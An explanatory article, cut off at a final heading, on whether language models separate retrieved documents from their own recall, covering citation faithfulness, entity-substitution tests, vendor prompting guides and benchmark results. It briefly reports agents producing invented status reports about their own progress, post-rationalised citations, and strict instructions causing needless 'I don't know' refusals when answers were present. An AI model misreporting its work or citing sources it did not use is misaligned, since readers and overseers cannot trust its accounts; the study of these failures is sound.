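# Do language models keep retrieved sources apart from their own recall when told to?

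## What does it mean to keep sources and recall apart?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Many chatbots and research assistants built on these models can search the web or read documents that a user supplies. Their answers can then come from the text they retrieve or are given, or from what the model learned in training. Developers often instruct the model to keep the two apart. They tell it to mark which statements come from the documents, acknowledge contradictions, and retry failed searches with different wording. It is hard to check whether models comply, because a sentence reads the same whether the model copied it from a document or recalled it from training.

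### Two stores of information

A model's recall is what it can state from training alone, without consulting a document. Researchers mostly call this "parametric knowledge", after the parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?* (Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer, 2020) illustrates how a model acquires it. Google's T5, the model used in the paper, was trained to fill in words blanked out of sentences, such as one about President Franklin D. Roosevelt's birth in January 1882. Facts like this ended up in its weights, without being taught separately, because they helped it fill in the blanks.

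Roberts and colleagues then trained T5 to answer questions without consulting any documents, which they compared to a closed-book exam. On Natural Questions, a set of real web queries, the version with 220 million parameters got 25.9% right and the version with 11 billion got 32.6%. *NanoKnow* (2026) also reports that larger models recall more, in its case for nanochat, a family of small open models. But T5's knowledge is spread through its parameters "in an inexplicable way", as Roberts and colleagues put it, so an engineer can't open an entry for France or see which web page it came from. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) notes that knowledge in weights is hard to update and its origin is difficult to trace.

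A retrieved source is a passage, web page or tool result that enters the model's input while it works on a question. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the standard method, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They cut a copy of Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words each. A search component turned the question and every chunk into lists of numbers and picked the chunks whose lists best matched the question's. The system then joined a chosen chunk to the question, and a language model wrote the answer from the combined text.

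A search agent issues its own queries. *AgentIR* (2026) describes the usual loop, in which the model writes some reasoning and then a query, receives the results, and either writes another query or gives a final answer. Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, reduce the agent's tools to three: "search" returns titles, addresses and snippets, "fetch" returns a whole page, and "stop" ends the run. MiroThinker-30B, an open model, averaged about 47 steps per task on BrowseComp, a test that requires finding hard-to-find facts on the web.

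### Why the text carries no label of origin

Retrieved passages reach the model as text in its input, however they were found. The model predicts each next word by processing the whole input with its weights, even when it copies a passage word for word. The output is a string of words with no separate record of where each one came from. The model also predicts the citation number after a sentence, in the same way as it predicts the sentence.

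Lewis and colleagues found that their system combined a retrieved document with its own recall to write a single book title. They asked the system for a quiz clue whose answer was Ernest Hemingway. One version computed how much each retrieved document contributed to each word. At the word "Sun", the document that mentioned *The Sun Also Rises* dominated, but after that word the contributions evened out. Lewis and colleagues suspected that the system was finishing the title from recall, so they gave the opening words to the same kind of language model with no documents, and it completed the title. Even this unusually transparent system divided the credit only among documents and did not measure how much came from recall.

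Mixing retrieved sources with recall is often useful. Lewis and colleagues' system correctly answered 11.8% of the Natural Questions items for which no retrieved passage contained the right answer. It did so by recall, either alone or helped by clues in the passages. A system that could only copy from the passages would have scored zero on these items. But a reader cannot see when a system is mixing the two. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, call the arrangement an "ambiguous and opaque division of labour".

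### One question, three documents

*Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov et al., 2026) reports experiments on four open models (OLMo-3-7B, OLMo-3.1-32B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B). It illustrates them with the question "What is the capital of France?" and a one-sentence document that varies from run to run. One version gives Paris, one gives Tokyo, and one is about snow. The instruction tells the model to use a relevant document even if it conflicts with the model's own knowledge, and to answer from that knowledge otherwise. Suppose the model answers "Paris" when it has no document.

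| Document | Answer | Is it true? | Does the document support it? | Did the document produce it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of France is Paris | Paris | Yes | Yes | Impossible to tell |
| The capital of France is Tokyo | Tokyo | No | Yes | Yes |
| The capital of France is Tokyo | Paris | Yes | No | No |
| Snow melted slowly on the hills | Paris | Yes | No | No |

With the snow document, "Paris" can only have come from recall. With the Tokyo document, "Tokyo" came from the page, and "Paris" came from recall, in breach of the instruction. With the Paris document, the answer would be the same whether it came from the page or from recall, so we can't tell which the model used. This is also the most common situation in ordinary use, where most documents are right about most things and a large model already recalls many of those things.

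The last three columns of the table cover truth, support and provenance, which people often confuse. A claim is true if it matches the world. A passage supports a claim if it contains what the claim asserts. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) cites a useful test for support, which is whether a person could put "According to" and the name of the source in front of the claim. If a document says that the capital of France is Tokyo, then "According to the document, the capital of France is Tokyo" passes, even though the claim is false. Provenance is where the claim came from, either the passage or the model's recall. The paper notes that researchers had been using "attribution" both for finding a text that agrees with an output, which it calls corroborative, and for finding a text that helped to cause the output,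 which it calls contributive.

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) apply the distinction to citations in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. They call a citation correct if the cited document supports the statement, and faithful only if the document also causally influenced the statement. A citation can therefore be correct but unfaithful if the model answers from recall and then cites a passage that happens to agree, which they call post-rationalisation. Estimates of how often this happens range from about 1% of checkable claims to more than half of all citations, depending on the model and the method.

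Checking the citation against the page cannot show whether the model used the passage or its own recall. The check compares only the claim and the passage, and in the Paris case both are the same either way, so the result must be too. A better checker or a more careful human reader would not help, because they would have only the same two texts to compare.

A reader who sees a citation will usually assume that the answer depended on the source and would have changed if the source had been different. Whether the answer depended on the source hardly matters for a fact like the capital of France, if the claim is true and the cited page confirms it. It does matter when facts change, or when the document was supplied to overrule what the model learned in training. If a model generates an answer first and then searches for a passage that supports it, it may also skip passages that contradict it,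 and the citation will make the evidence look more one-sided than it was. Wallat and colleagues worry most about law and medicine, where the documents are complex and readers are least able to check the substance on their own.

### The three rules and what a reader loses without them

The instructions under study come down to three rules, though their wording differs from prompt to prompt.

The model should mark where its claims come from. Otherwise, a reader cannot tell which sentences are based on a page she can open and which are based on training data that may be years old. For example, a summary of a company's annual report might name the chief executive even though the report never does. The name might be right, or it might belong to someone who held the post when training ended but has since left, and the reader could not tell which from the sentence alone.

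The model should deal with contradictions, which come in two kinds. A memory-source conflict is a disagreement between a retrieved source and the model's recall, as with the Tokyo document. A source-source conflict is a disagreement between retrieved sources, as when a search returns both the Paris and Tokyo documents. *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* (2024) treats them as separate lines of research. This makes sense because a model could handle a source-source conflict without any recall on the subject. Sources can disagree for reasons other than planted falsehoods. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) sorts such conflicts into six types: misinformation, inferential, temporal, granularity, perspective and ambiguity. For example, two pages written ten years apart can contradict each other even if neither was meant to deceive.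 If the model silently picks a side, the reader never learns of the conflict, which is harmless with Paris and Tokyo but could be serious if two sources gave different doses of a drug.

When a search fails, the model should try reformulation, which means changing the wording or angle of the query. An agent that repeats the same failed query may report that no evidence exists when a better query would have found it. Or it may fill the gap from recall, and then the reader again can't tell where the claim came from. Abstention, which means declining to answer or stating that the evidence does not settle the matter, is honest, but it is a poor choice if searching with a synonym would have found the evidence.

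All three failures that the rules address turn up in recorded runs. Yu and colleagues had two research agents write reports on 100 tasks each and used GPT-5 to identify what went wrong. It flagged material weakly grounded in the sources, including gaps filled from recall, in 25 reports by an agent running on GPT-5 and 80 by one running on Step-3.5-Flash. It flagged neglected contradictions or over-reliance on particular sources in 10 of the first agent's reports and 23 of the second's. In a separate test of search agents on 100 BrowseComp tasks, it faulted MiroThinker-30B's queries in 47, a count that includes vague queries as well as near-identical repeats. A model's verdicts on other models' transcripts are rough evidence, and none of these systems is among the strongest at the end of 2026.

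### How anyone can test compliance

To grade a model's labels, a tester needs to know the right label beforehand. Since the text doesn't show where it came from, she has to build cases in which the origin is known.

She starts with the closed-book answer, which the model gives without a source and which shows what recall would contribute. The snow document serves the same purpose. Afendulev and colleagues put this neutral filler where the document would go and kept a fact only if the model still gave the true answer. One question may not be enough, however, because models tend to agree with whatever a yes-or-no question suggests. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) therefore counted something as part of a model's recall only if the model gave the same answer under several phrasings and also rejected the alternative. They treat the result as a lower bound, so a model may well know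 things that it fails to produce when asked.

The next step is to make the source disagree with recall. In counterfactual substitution, the tester swaps a fact in the sources for a false one and sees which version the model reports. Its common form, entity substitution, dates to Longpre and colleagues in 2021. They took a question about whom the United States fought in the First World War and replaced "Germany" with "Taiwan" throughout the accompanying passage. A model that then answers "Taiwan" has used the passage, while one that still answers "Germany" has relied on recall.

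They summarised the outcome over many questions in a memorisation ratio, counting only questions that the model had answered correctly from the unaltered passage:

M_R = p_o / (p_o + p_s)

Here p_o is the share of answers that repeat the original fact and p_s is the share that give the substitute. If 15 answers in 100 repeat the original, 60 give the substitute and 25 give something else, the ratio is 15/(15 + 60), or 0.2. The ratio leaves out the other 25 answers, so a low ratio does not by itself mean that the model read the passage well. By 2024 entity substitution had become the most popular way to test models on conflicting knowledge, according to *Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems* (2024).

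Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, applied the method to citations. In terms of the French example, the model has answered "Paris" and cited the Paris document. The tester replaces "Paris" with "Tokyo" everywhere in the retrieved text, including titles, which would otherwise still reveal the old answer, and asks the question again. An answer of "Tokyo" counts as coming from the document, and "Paris" counts as recall. If both names appear, or neither, she discards the case. She also leaves out any question that contains the word "Paris", since she cannot edit the question.

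Editing the document makes copying and recall give different answers, which the Paris document could not do. But the test shows only what the model does with the edited document. The tester has to infer from that what it did with the real one, and the inference can be wrong. When Abbas and colleagues moved a false date from a few years off to more than a century off, the share of answers that counted as recall more than tripled on one model, Qwen2.5-7B. The original answers had not changed between those runs, so their origin cannot have changed either. Only the edited passage had changed, by becoming more absurd. A model might copy "Paris" from an accurate document and still fall back on recall when the document says "Tokyo".

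The tests also differ from ordinary use. Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, reports that knowledge conflicts are rare in text that a real search returns, and that artificial datasets exaggerate their influence. She also reports a surprising finding from her group's work, that models followed altered documents more readily on facts that never change than on facts that change often. A capital city is therefore close to the easiest case for a planted document, and a model that answers "Tokyo" because a document says so may be less likely to follow an altered document about last year's election.

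The other two rules are easier to check. For conflicts between sources, a tester can supply two passages that disagree and see whether the answer mentions both positions, as Sun and colleagues did in one of their tasks. For failed searches, the tester can read the log, which lists every query in order, and look for repeats.

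## How do prompts word these rules?

Developers usually put such rules in a system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's question. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish guides with sample wording for their own models. Most of the rules are only a line or two long, but they require quite different things, and some guides contain instructions that conflict with each other.

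### Where the answer may come from

The strictest prompts tell the model to use only the sources. Google's *Prompt design strategies* includes the sentence "Respond with only the text provided" in an example prompt about a wifi router whose yellow light is blinking slowly. The prompt also supplies troubleshooting text, and the model copies out the instruction for that symptom. Anthropic's *Reduce hallucinations* advises developers to tell Claude, Anthropic's model, to use only the supplied documents and not its general knowledge. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4* has the line "Base claims only on provided context or tool outputs."

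The January 2026 version of Google's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* warns that the model may answer from its own knowledge even when the supplied text contradicts it. For example, a prompt that describes crabs as fictional may not stop the model from treating them as real. Google therefore offers a sample prompt for a "strictly grounded assistant", which tells the model not to use its own knowledge or common sense, not to infer anything, and to treat any fact missing from the text as "completely untruthful". If the text does not contain the exact answer, the model must say that the information is not available.

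The last two rules can conflict. Suppose the only document is the one about snow, and the user asks whether Paris is the capital of France. Under one rule the model should treat the claim as false, and under the other it should treat the information as unavailable. OpenAI prefers the second. According to the June 2026 version of its *GPT-5.5 prompting guide*, a lack of evidence "shouldn't automatically become a factual 'no.'"

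A looser design lets the model fall back on recall, as the instruction in Afendulev and colleagues' experiments does. OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 Prompting Guide* (Singh and Okcular, 2025) comes close to this. Its sample prompt includes the line "Prefer tools over internal knowledge", which applies when the model needs fresh data or data about the user, or when it refers to a specific ID, web address or document title. The model can use recall for everything else. If it has no tools and the facts may have changed recently, it should answer in general terms and mention that the details may have changed.

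A developer could also ask for two separate answers, one from the documents and one from recall. With the Tokyo document, the model would give Tokyo as the document's answer and Paris as its own. The reader would see the disagreement even if the model did not detect it. The response would be longer, though, and would usually give the same answer twice. The advice on grounding and research in these OpenAI, Anthropic and Google guides does not include this instruction.

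### Marking each claim

Most of the guides use citations for marking, and small differences in wording change what the model has to do. Singh and Okcular ask for citations for "all web-derived information". Read literally, this is a rule about provenance, because a claim is web-derived only if it came from a web page. OpenAI's *Citation Formatting* tells the model to cite only sources that "directly support the cited text", which is a rule about support. If the model recalls that Paris is the capital of France and a retrieved page agrees, the support rule allows it to cite the page, but the provenance rule does not, because the answer didn't come from the page.

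The guides rarely ask the model to label recall. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 guide asks for labels on inferences and assumptions but not on facts from memory, since its grounding rules do not allow such facts. If the model includes one anyway, the only sign is a missing citation, and citations can be missing for other reasons. For example, Singh and Okcular's prompt for a web research agent places citations after each paragraph, or each block of closely related sentences, that contains "non-obvious" claims from the web. A sentence without a citation might therefore be recall, too obvious to need a source, or covered by the citation at the end of its paragraph or block.

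OpenAI's GPT-5.5 guide tells the model to "distinguish source-backed facts from creative wording" when it writes slides, marketing copy and similar drafts. Claims about products, customers, dates and figures must come from retrieved or supplied facts and carry citations, while the model can word the rest freely. If it has little to cite, it should write a generic draft with placeholders or labelled assumptions.

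Anthropic favours quotations. For long documents, it advises developers to have Claude copy out the relevant passages first and then work from those. In another of its sample prompts, Claude first drafts a press release, then looks for a direct quotation to support each claim and deletes any claim without one, leaving empty brackets in its place. This should remove unsupported claims, but it is also likely to produce post-rationalised citations, which point to passages Claude didn't rely on when it wrote the claims.

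Anthropic's research product also adds citations last. *How we built our multi-agent research system* (Anthropic, June 2025) describes a lead agent that sends out other agents to search and combines what they find. A separate citation agent then goes through the finished report and the documents to work out where citations belong. This agent can look for a passage that supports each sentence, but because it didn't write the report, it can't tell whether the sentence came from that passage.

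### How a citation reaches the reader

The model and ordinary software produce a citation together. First, the developer chooses a citable unit, the smallest piece of a source that the model can point to. In its citation guide, OpenAI compares three sizes. Citing a whole document is simple but gives the reader little idea where to look. A range of lines is more precise, though harder for the model to cite. For most systems, OpenAI recommends a mid-sized block, such as a paragraph of a contract.

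Each unit then needs an identifier, which the model sees next to the text. In OpenAI's scheme, "turn0file1" is the second file that the first tool call returned, since both counts start at zero. To cite it, the model writes a special opening character, the word "cite", the identifier and a special closing character, with separators in between. It can add a line range such as L8-L13. OpenAI recommends its own special characters because they closely match the ones in its models' training. It warns that unfamiliar formats cause more errors, especially when the model does little reasoning or the task is hard.

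After the model answers, a program finds the markers so that the developer can turn them into links. OpenAI's sample code for this step checks only their format. The identifier must consist of letters, digits, hyphens and underscores, and any line range must be correctly formatted. A correctly formatted marker for a nonexistent file would pass unless the developer also looked it up in the list of real sources. That lookup would still not compare the claim with the passage.

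Anthropic builds much of this into Claude's API. According to its *Citations* page, the software splits plain text and PDFs into sentences, and Claude writes its citations in a standard internal format. The software then converts these into the cited text and its character positions or page numbers. In the May 2026 version of the page, Anthropic guaranteed "valid pointers to the provided documents". This rules out invented sources, but a valid pointer can still lead to a passage that does not support the claim.

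Some claims may also get no citation. In the November 2026 version, Anthropic tells developers who extract data from documents to check that each field has a value and at least one citation, because the interface guarantees neither. A prompt that asks only for JSON, a common data format, may produce few citations or none.

### Stating a contradiction or resolving it

In December 2025, Singh and Okcular's web search rules addressed conflicts between sources with only the words "resolve contradictions". A model could comply by investigating until it found out why the sources differed, or by choosing the likelier version and leaving out the other. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 guide is clearer: "If sources conflict, state the conflict explicitly and attribute each side." But a separate block in the guide contains a three-step research routine whose last step is again to "resolve contradictions".

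Developers may well copy the research routine without the block about stating conflicts, because OpenAI's *Upgrading to GPT-5.4* recommends a default set of blocks for research work that includes the routine but not that block. Developers who used only the default set would tell the model to resolve contradictions but not to report them.

Two of the optional rules in OpenAI's citation guide can conflict. One tells the model to ignore less reputable websites unless they are the only source, and a later one tells it not to ignore a relevant source because of its low quality. If an obscure blog disagreed with a newspaper, a model following the first rule would leave out the disagreement, while a model following the second would include it.

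The December 2026 version of Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* encourages developers to have Claude verify information across several sources. A sample prompt also has Claude develop competing hypotheses and track its confidence. The advice on research doesn't cover what the final answer should say if the sources still disagree. Anthropic is more definite about disagreements between documents and people. In a sample for agents that handle financial records, Claude must keep the documents' figures as the main version of any report. If someone requests a change that the documents don't support, Claude must put it in a separate, labelled what-if version.

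These rules all concern disagreements within the model's input. Conflicts between the supplied text and the model's own recall get much less attention. Among these guides, only Google's Gemini 3 guide discusses them directly, and it recommends telling the model to treat the supplied text as the only source of truth. If that text says the capital of France is Tokyo, a model that follows the instruction will answer "Tokyo", and the instruction doesn't permit it to add a warning.

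### When to search again and when to stop

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 guide describes a common failure in which the model treats an empty or narrow search result as final. Its sample prompt requires at least one or two fallback strategies, such as different wording, broader filters, another source, or first looking up something the search depends on. The model may report that it found nothing only after these attempts, and it must list what it tried. The list helps readers judge whether the abstention was reasonable.

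Anthropic's engineers also ran into the opposite problem. Some of their early research agents went on searching endlessly for sources that did not exist, according to Anthropic's account of the system. Agents also tended to begin with long, specific queries that returned few results, so the engineers told them to start with short, broad ones and then narrow down. They wrote budgets into the prompt too:

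- one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls for a simple fact
- two to four agents with 10 to 15 calls each for a direct comparison
- possibly more than ten agents for complex research.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 guide has what it calls a retrieval budget, which sets conditions instead of numbers. For an ordinary question, the model does one broad search and answers if the top results contain enough to cite. It may search again only in these cases:

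- The results do not answer the core question.
- A required fact or source is missing.
- The user asked for a comparison or complete coverage.
- The model has to read a particular document.
- The answer would otherwise contain an important unsupported claim.

The budget does not allow another search just to improve phrasing or add examples. It also does not list disagreement among the top results as a reason to search again, so a model that followed it exactly could find a contradiction and stop searching.

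Singh and Okcular had asked for much more searching. Their research agent must never rely on a single query and must keep searching until further queries are unlikely to change the answer materially. The two prompts suit different products, an everyday assistant and a research agent, but a developer who pasted both into one system prompt would give the model incompatible instructions.

### A short prompt, line by line

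The following invented prompt contains all three rules, along with a limit on searching.

1. Answer from the search results. Use your own knowledge only for points they do not cover.
2. Put the source's ID after every claim you take from it. Write "from memory" after every other claim.
3. If the sources conflict with each other or with what you know, say so and give each side.
4. If a search finds nothing useful, try different wording before you answer.
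5. Stop searching once you have enough evidence.

Suppose a user asks how long a company's chief executive had been in the job when a merger closed. A search returns an annual report that gives her start date as March 2019 and the merger's closing date as June 2023.

The effect of line 1 depends on how the model interprets the word "cover". The report gives both dates but not the length of time between them. If the model treats the question as not covered, it may answer from recall, even though it could get the answer by subtracting one date from the other.

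If the model subtracts, it gets four years and three months, and line 2 requires a label. The figure is neither in the report nor from memory. The companies' rules differ on whether such inferences are allowed, and Google's differ within one guide. Google warns that an instruction like "do not infer" is too broad and may stop the model from doing basic arithmetic. It recommends asking for deductions based strictly on the text, yet its "strictly grounded" sample forbids inference.

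| Rule | Answer that complies |
|---|---|
| Google's "strictly grounded" prompt | The information is not available |
| Google's advice on deduction | Four years and three months |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.4 grounding rules | Four years and three months, labelled as an inference |
| Anthropic's check for direct quotations | No figure, unless the two dates together count as support |

Many inferences also combine the report with the model's recall. If the report puts the company's head office in Lyon and the model writes that the company is French, the city came from the report and the country from recall, so neither label fits the whole claim. The word "take" in line 2 causes another problem, because it makes the rule depend on where a claim came from. When the report and the model's recall agree, the model would have to track which of them it had used.

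Line 3 leaves unclear what counts as a conflict. One page may give the company "about 500" employees and another 512, which most people would not call a contradiction. Two pages from different years may name different chief executives, and both may have been right when they appeared. The phrase "what you know" is even harder to apply, because the line does not specify how sure the model has to be. If the model reports every faint mismatch with its training data, the answer will be hard to find among the warnings, and many of them will be wrong because the training data is old. Line 3 is also hard to reconcile with line 1. The model has to consult its own knowledge to notice that a source contradicts it, but line 1 allows that knowledge only where the sources are silent, so a cautious model could obey line 1 by never mentioning the conflict.

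Line 4 leaves open whether a page on the right topic without the answer counts as "nothing useful", and whether swapping one word for a synonym counts as different wording. It is also unclear whether line 4 applies before or after line 1. After one failed search, the model could decide that the sources do not cover the point and answer from memory, even if the developer wanted it to search again first.

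In line 5, "enough" might mean one page that answers the question or two that agree. The choice affects line 3, because a model that stops at the first answer won't retrieve a second page that contradicts it.

A developer can settle most of these points by adding a sentence to the prompt. For example, she could tell the model to treat a calculation from cited figures as sourced and to show the figures. But each added sentence makes the prompt longer, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 guide warns that detailed instructions written for older models can add noise or make the answers mechanical.

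### Advice without compliance rates

These guides are advice, and they seldom report how often models follow the rules. OpenAI describes the patterns in its GPT-5.4 guide as "observed defaults, not guarantees" and recommends starting with the smallest prompt that passes the developer's own tests. Singh and Okcular base their recommendations on internal testing and customer feedback but publish no figures. Anthropic states that letting a model say "I don't know" can "drastically reduce false information", but gives no figure. In the October 2025 version of the same page, Anthropic added that its techniques do not eliminate false statements. Anthropic writes that its sample text for financial agents "guides Claude and doesn't enforce anything", and it recommends that a person approve each tool call that can move money.

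The sample prompts in *Using GPT-6.2*, OpenAI's guide from December 2026, contain no search or citation rules. They cover writing style, finishing tasks, coding and web design. OpenAI chose them to address behaviour it had seen in the GPT-6.2 models. These models may therefore need less instruction about sources, but the guide includes no results to confirm this.

Anthropic recommends a related rule for long unattended runs, which is to tell Claude Fable 5 to check each claim about its progress against a tool result before reporting it. Anthropic reports that in its tests this nearly eliminated invented status reports, even on tasks designed to provoke them. The rule covers an agent's account of its own work, such as whether its tests passed. Those claims are easier to check against a log than facts the model could have either read or remembered.

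## Do models answer from the source they are told to use?

Researchers can test whether a model follows a rule such as "use only the document" by changing only the instruction between prompts. *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (2024) describes the basic design. Two prompts contain the same question and the same false sentence about the capital of France, but one instructs the model to answer from the sentence and the other from its own recall. If the model gives the same answer twice, it has failed to follow one of the instructions. Models usually change their answers in such tests, but often less than the instruction requires.

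### Five tasks built on the same facts

Sun and colleagues extended this design to five tasks. They took questions from two existing datasets, ConflictQA and WikiContradict, in which real texts support more than one answer, and kept those on which the model held a consistent view. One question asks for the most common occupation in the village of Kodimunai. Suppose the model believes that it is fishing. It then sees one of these passages:

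- an agreeing passage, which describes the residents' fishing jobs
- a plausible contradiction from the same dataset, according to which many residents work in fields like IT, medicine and engineering
- an implausible contradiction, which GPT-4o produced by editing the agreeing passage until it was hard to believe.

One of the examples that guided GPT-4o had the US Navy adopting a torpedo in 1752 instead of the 1890s.

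| Task | What the prompt asks for | Right response to a contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Copy the sentence that answers the question | The passage's sentence |
| Document only | Answer only from the passage | The passage's answer |
| Recall only | Ignore the passage and answer from belief | The model's own answer |
| Both | Combine the passage with own knowledge | Both answers |
| Two passages | Answer from an agreeing and a contradicting passage | Both answers |

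All the tasks except extraction were multiple-choice because GPT-4o had graded free-text answers unreliably. In one case, a passage recommended treating toothache at home with sandpaper and motor oil. The question was whether home treatment was possible, and the expected answer was yes. One response repeated the passage, but GPT-4o marked it incorrect because the advice was dangerous. GPT-4o was supposed to judge the response only against the expected answer, but it relied on its own knowledge instead.

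The next table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers from the five open models.

| Model | Document only: agreeing | Plausible | Implausible | Recall only: agreeing | Plausible | Implausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 65.3 | 28.5 | 38.2 | 62.6 | 18.4 | 51.4 |
| OLMo2-7B | 56.8 | 48.9 | 55.1 | 55.7 | 11.9 | 31.2 |
| OLMo2-13B | 25.9 | 16.0 | 4.8 | 57.5 | 31.6 | 50.4 |
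| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.8 | 47.2 | 42.6 | 82.8 | 48.5 | 62.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 87.4 | 70.2 | 41.6 | 76.7 | 25.7 | 48.4 |

Every model did worse when the passage contradicted its recall, whichever source the prompt named. On the recall-only task, GPT-5.2, the only closed model in the study, scored 89.2% with agreeing passages, 33.7% with plausible contradictions and 71.8% with implausible ones. On the document-only task, it scored about 31 points lower with implausible contradictions than with agreeing passages. Both Qwen models had larger drops of this kind, although the paper calls GPT-5.2's the largest.

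The models could find the relevant text. On extraction, which the paper scores by overlap with the right sentence, all five open models did better with implausible passages than with passages that agreed with their recall. Their errors on the document-only task therefore had another cause, probably recall. But recall can't explain all the errors. OLMo2-13B got only 25.9% right on the document-only task even when the passage and its recall agreed, so it had trouble with the task itself. Comparisons between models are rough because each model had its own set of questions, from 177 for OLMo2-7B to 7,250 for GPT-5.2.

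When Sun and colleagues made the passages more persuasive by adding an explanation of why the contradicting answer was right, Qwen2.5-14B's score rose from 70.2% to 85.5% on the document-only task and fell from 25.7% to 4.1% on the recall-only task. Repeating the original passage until it was equally long also raised the document-only score, but lowered the recall-only score less.

The models did worst when they had to give both views. With plausible contradictions, Mistral-7B and the two OLMo2 models never chose exactly the two right answers, and the Qwen models did so 0.5% and 2.1% of the time. The paper's main measure for this task, F1, makes the results look much better, at 61.5 out of 100 for Qwen2.5-7B. F1 combines the share of chosen answers that are right with the share of right answers that the model chose. A model that picks one of the two right answers and nothing else scores 1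 on the former and ½ on the latter:

F1 = (2 × 1 × ½) / (1 + ½) ≈ 0.67

We would therefore expect a model that nearly always gives one side to score around 60. GPT-5.2 scored in that range on the two-passage task, with 59.7 and 66.6. The prompt for combining sources may partly explain these scores. It told the model to use both sources and list every correct choice, but did not tell it to report disagreements. A model that weighed the evidence and settled on one answer would arguably have followed the prompt.

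Firmer wording did not consistently help. Sun and colleagues compared "Try to answer based on", a neutral version, and "You MUST strictly and exclusively use". From the weakest wording to the strongest, Mistral-7B's average across tasks rose from 45.7 to 49.5, while OLMo2-7B's fell from 45.2 to 30.8. They concluded that the pattern of results was the same at every strength. But in this test, under the neutral wording, Mistral-7B did better on the document-only task with plausible contradictions (57.5) than with agreeing passages (44.8). This reverses the main result, and the paper does not explain it.

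### Three user needs and three kinds of passage

Developers often want something between "only the document" and "only your memory". Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Adapt to Varying User Needs?*, tested three such instructions. Under "context only", the model must use any relevant passage even if it is incorrect, and otherwise reply "I don't know". Under "context first", it falls back on its own knowledge if no passage is relevant. Under "memory first", it uses its own knowledge when it is certain and the passages when it is not. With the documents about France from earlier, and a model that is certain of Paris, the right answers would be these:

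| Instruction | Paris document | Tokyo document | Snow document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context only | Paris | Tokyo | I don't know |
| Context first | Paris | Tokyo | Paris |
| Memory first | Paris | Paris | Paris |

Wu and colleagues tested Llama-3.1 (8B and 70B) and Qwen2.5 (7B and 72B) on HotpotQA, DisentQA and URAQ. DisentQA was designed to separate retrieved knowledge from the model's own recall, and URAQ is their own set of 231 questions that take four steps of reasoning. Each prompt contained between 1 and 1,000 passages, at most one of which was relevant.

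No model got more than half the questions right in all nine combinations, and Llama-3.1-8B came close to zero. One wrong answer in nine fails the whole question, so even a model that was right 90% of the time in each combination would pass only 39% of questions (0.9⁹) if its errors were independent. Within each family the larger model did much better, by up to 37.7 points on DisentQA for Qwen2.5 and 36.3 for Llama-3.1.

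The context-only instruction had opposite effects on the two model families. When a HotpotQA passage contradicted the model's recall, Qwen2.5 models scored up to nearly 20 points higher with this instruction than with the looser ones, while Llama-3.1 models scored up to 10.2 points lower. When every passage was irrelevant, Qwen2.5 kept correctly replying "I don't know" however many passages there were, while Llama-3.1's accuracy fell by up to 60.1 points as the number grew.

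Some errors had more to do with the answer format than with the choice of source. The prompts asked for a number, a yes or no, or the name of something. When asked whether plants make their food by photosynthesis or "moonthesis", a model given one irrelevant passage replied "No". Given 1,000 passages, it explained photosynthesis correctly but did not use the required format. Wu and colleagues sampled cases in which the larger models had failed with one passage and succeeded with 1,000, and found this pattern in 56% to 84% of them. So higher accuracy with longer prompts does not necessarily mean that the models followed the rule about sources better.

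### Stricter rules produce more refusals

Restricting a model to its documents also lowered scores when the documents were good. On HotpotQA with a matching passage, the context-only instruction lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score by up to 12.1 points and Llama-3.1-8B's by up to 4.1. Wu and colleagues sampled questions that models got wrong under this instruction but right under looser ones. Between 52% and 98% of the errors, depending on the model and dataset, were "I don't know", even though the answer was in the prompt.

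*MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) measured this trade-off on six open models: Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B, OLMo-2-13B and three sizes of Qwen3. Its 959 multiple-choice questions ask about a particular time, place or entity, such as the minimum wage in California on 1 January 2015. The models answered once without guidance on how to use the passages, then again with an instruction to use only passages that apply to the question, not to correct them with outside knowledge, and to abstain if applicable passages were missing or in conflict. The table gives the share of responses that matched what the instruction requires, averaged over the models.

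| Passage supplied | Required response | Without instruction | With instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct answer | 98.7% | 91.3% |
| False | The false answer | 75.4% | 69.4% |
| True, but about another time, place or entity | Abstain | 12.2% | 77.9% |
| Correct, plus the inapplicable one | Correct answer | 98.8% | 93.8% |
| Correct, plus the false one | Abstain | 1.7% | 44.5% |

With the instruction, the models abstained far more often where the rule required it, but they also gave fewer correct answers when the right passage was there. They were even slightly less likely to follow a false passage, probably because the instruction allowed them to abstain. With the inapplicable passage alone, correct answers fell from 56.8% to 7.0%. Following the rule requires this drop, since those answers could only have come from recall, but a user who just wanted the right minimum wage would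 be worse off.

The models still gave the figure for the other year or place 15.1% of the time. One reason may be that they often failed to detect the mismatch. When Wang and colleagues asked whether such passages applied to the question, the models correctly answered no for only 62.4% of them. The instruction changed several things at once, so the results do not show which clause caused the refusals.

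### What else moves the choice

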